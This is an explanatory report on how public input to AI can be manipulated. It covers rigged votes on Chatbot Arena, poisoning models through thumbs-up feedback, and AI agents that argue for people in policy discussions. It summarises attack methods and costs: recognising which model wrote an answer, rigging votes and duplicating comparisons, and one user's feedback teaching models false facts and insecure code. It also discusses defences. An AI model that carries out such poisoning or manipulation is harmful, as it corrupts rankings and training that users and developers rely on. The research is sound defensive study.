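Researchers have measured the effect of rigged ratings more carefully on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, than in model training. Visitors to this public site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which many developers also use to learn from ratings in RLHF.

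*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could tell, more than 95% of the time, whether a particular model had written an answer. In simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes, moving a model up one place from anywhere between second and fifth took between 322 and 1,236 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Moving a model near the bottom up four places took only 381.

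The attacker needs far more conversations than votes, because the site picks the two models at random and most comparisons don't include hers. To get the 696 votes that would lift the second-ranked model to first, she would need about 45,000 conversations. The researchers estimate that attacking a site with no defenses would cost about $440, mostly for learning to recognize the model. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost her about $2.20, or roughly $99,000 for 45,000 conversations.

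Chatbot Arena's operators already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, the operators began adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. When the paper appeared, they knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

An attacker can also vote against her model's closest rivals in comparisons that don't include her model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this attack with the same kind of data. With 20,000 rigged votes, the attack raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker used only comparisons that included her model. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. The researchers tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong favorite, but the strictest filter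 they tested still left a gain of six or seven places.

Careless voters can do similar damage. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that rankings became unreliable when 10% of the votes were poor, whether the voters were malicious or just didn't care.

The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), shows that people can distort a ranking without casting dishonest votes. The researchers used a public set of more than 100,000 votes on 55 models. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when they added comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did unusually well. The added votes were copies of real ones, so each was a fair judgment of the two answers. Adding copies of other models that a model usually beat raised its rank by up to 15 places, and combining the two methods raised one model by 45.

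Elections have had the second problem too. The Bradley–Terry model behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival ranked below them. Fleisig and colleagues cite research from Kiribati, which uses this rule in some elections, showing that politicians there have helped their favorites by nominating extra candidates. The same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru, where lower places earn far fewer points. With a similar change to the model ranking, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly.

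Larger rankings take proportionally more rigged votes to move. In the set of 100,000 votes, a gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. The site's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same gain there might take about 100,000 rigged votes. None of these researchers tried to rig the live site, so its defenses might stop attacks that work in simulations.

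A higher rank changes a model's reputation but not its behavior. The Hungarian example still matters for any developer that trains on ratings of prompts the public chooses, because an organized group could send thousands of prompts on one subject. Even if the group rated every answer honestly, that subject would count for far more in training than most users would want. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, but whoever defined the groups would then decide how much each subject counted.

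### Feedback from ordinary users

Companies also collect ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots, and they can train models on those ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user with no special access could change a model for everyone through its feedback system. In their experiments, models learned invented facts, became more likely to write insecure code, and picked up false financial news.

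This is the most direct evidence that rigged input can change what a model does. The models came to treat false statements as true, so the effect went beyond tone or manners. It is less clear how much one user could change a commercial chatbot, which would depend on how much feedback the company used from other people and whether it checked for new factual claims before training.

Feedback buttons are also a poor way to learn what the public wants. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that 76% had used the thumbs buttons, but only 29% had written comments. Most were concerned with how well the model performed. They couldn't discuss their feedback with other users through ChatGPT or change it after submitting it. If few people use the buttons to express views about values, a small group that does so deliberately could supply much of what the company learns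 on the subject.

If a company publishes its proposed rules, outsiders have a chance to notice a strange one. A change that comes from thousands of button presses has no text to read, so the company has to test the trained model to find it. These tests work best when someone already suspects what to look for.

### Agents that speak for people

Most people will never have time to debate dozens of rules for AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, proposes having AI agents do it for them. Each agent interviews a person about a subject, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round. Another model, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion.

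The researchers first tried this with invented people, also played by language models. In 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended as early as possible. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some actions. This requirement may be sensible, but agents built on similar models may also tend to agree whatever their clients think. The invented people did affect the outcome, since they found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, compared with 69% for another group's policy.

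To create real disagreement, the researchers then had groups of five agents divide a budget among four priorities, such as different ways to deal with deepfakes. Across 5,947 of these discussions, people had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, and agents built on Mistral Large had the least.

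A second set of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how much these instructions matter. The researchers scored how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted, from 0 to 100. Having an agent in the discussion improved the match by 6.2 points over other groups' budgets.

| Change in the agent | Gain in the match (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | About 3.4 |
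| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | About 3.1 |
| States the person's preferences in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | About 1.8 |

If the effects are additive, the first three instructions are together worth about 9 points, more than the average benefit of having an agent at all. Someone who knew how to instruct her agent would have a large advantage over someone who didn't. If everyone learned how, the advantage would disappear, but the discussions would be longer and less cooperative.

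The researchers also tested the process on 746 Americans, who each tried three versions. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They considered being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves, though one said "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. In every version, the other group members were AI agents playing invented people, so no discussion included the views of two real people.

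Agents don't keep out false participants. An attacker who gets 41 accounts into the process gets 41 agents, each of which argues as fluently as anyone else's. Language models can already pose as people in online discussions, but here the organizers would supply the models that argue for her.

The agents give more control to whoever builds them. In these experiments, the researchers chose the subjects and the four priorities, wrote the agents' basic instructions, and picked a Gemini model as the Policy Writer. If Google used this process to set rules for Gemini, its models could interview the public, argue on the public's behalf, and write down the conclusion. A slight bias at each step could change the result without any fake accounts, and participants would see only that their agent had lost the argument.

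Letting people bring their own agents would take some of that control away from the company. But people's influence would then depend on which model they used and how well they could instruct it. A fairer arrangement might be for an outside organization to give everyone the same agent, with a fixed message length and a random speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a related idea, in which each agent gets a limited number of turns and chooses when to use them, but they haven't tested it.
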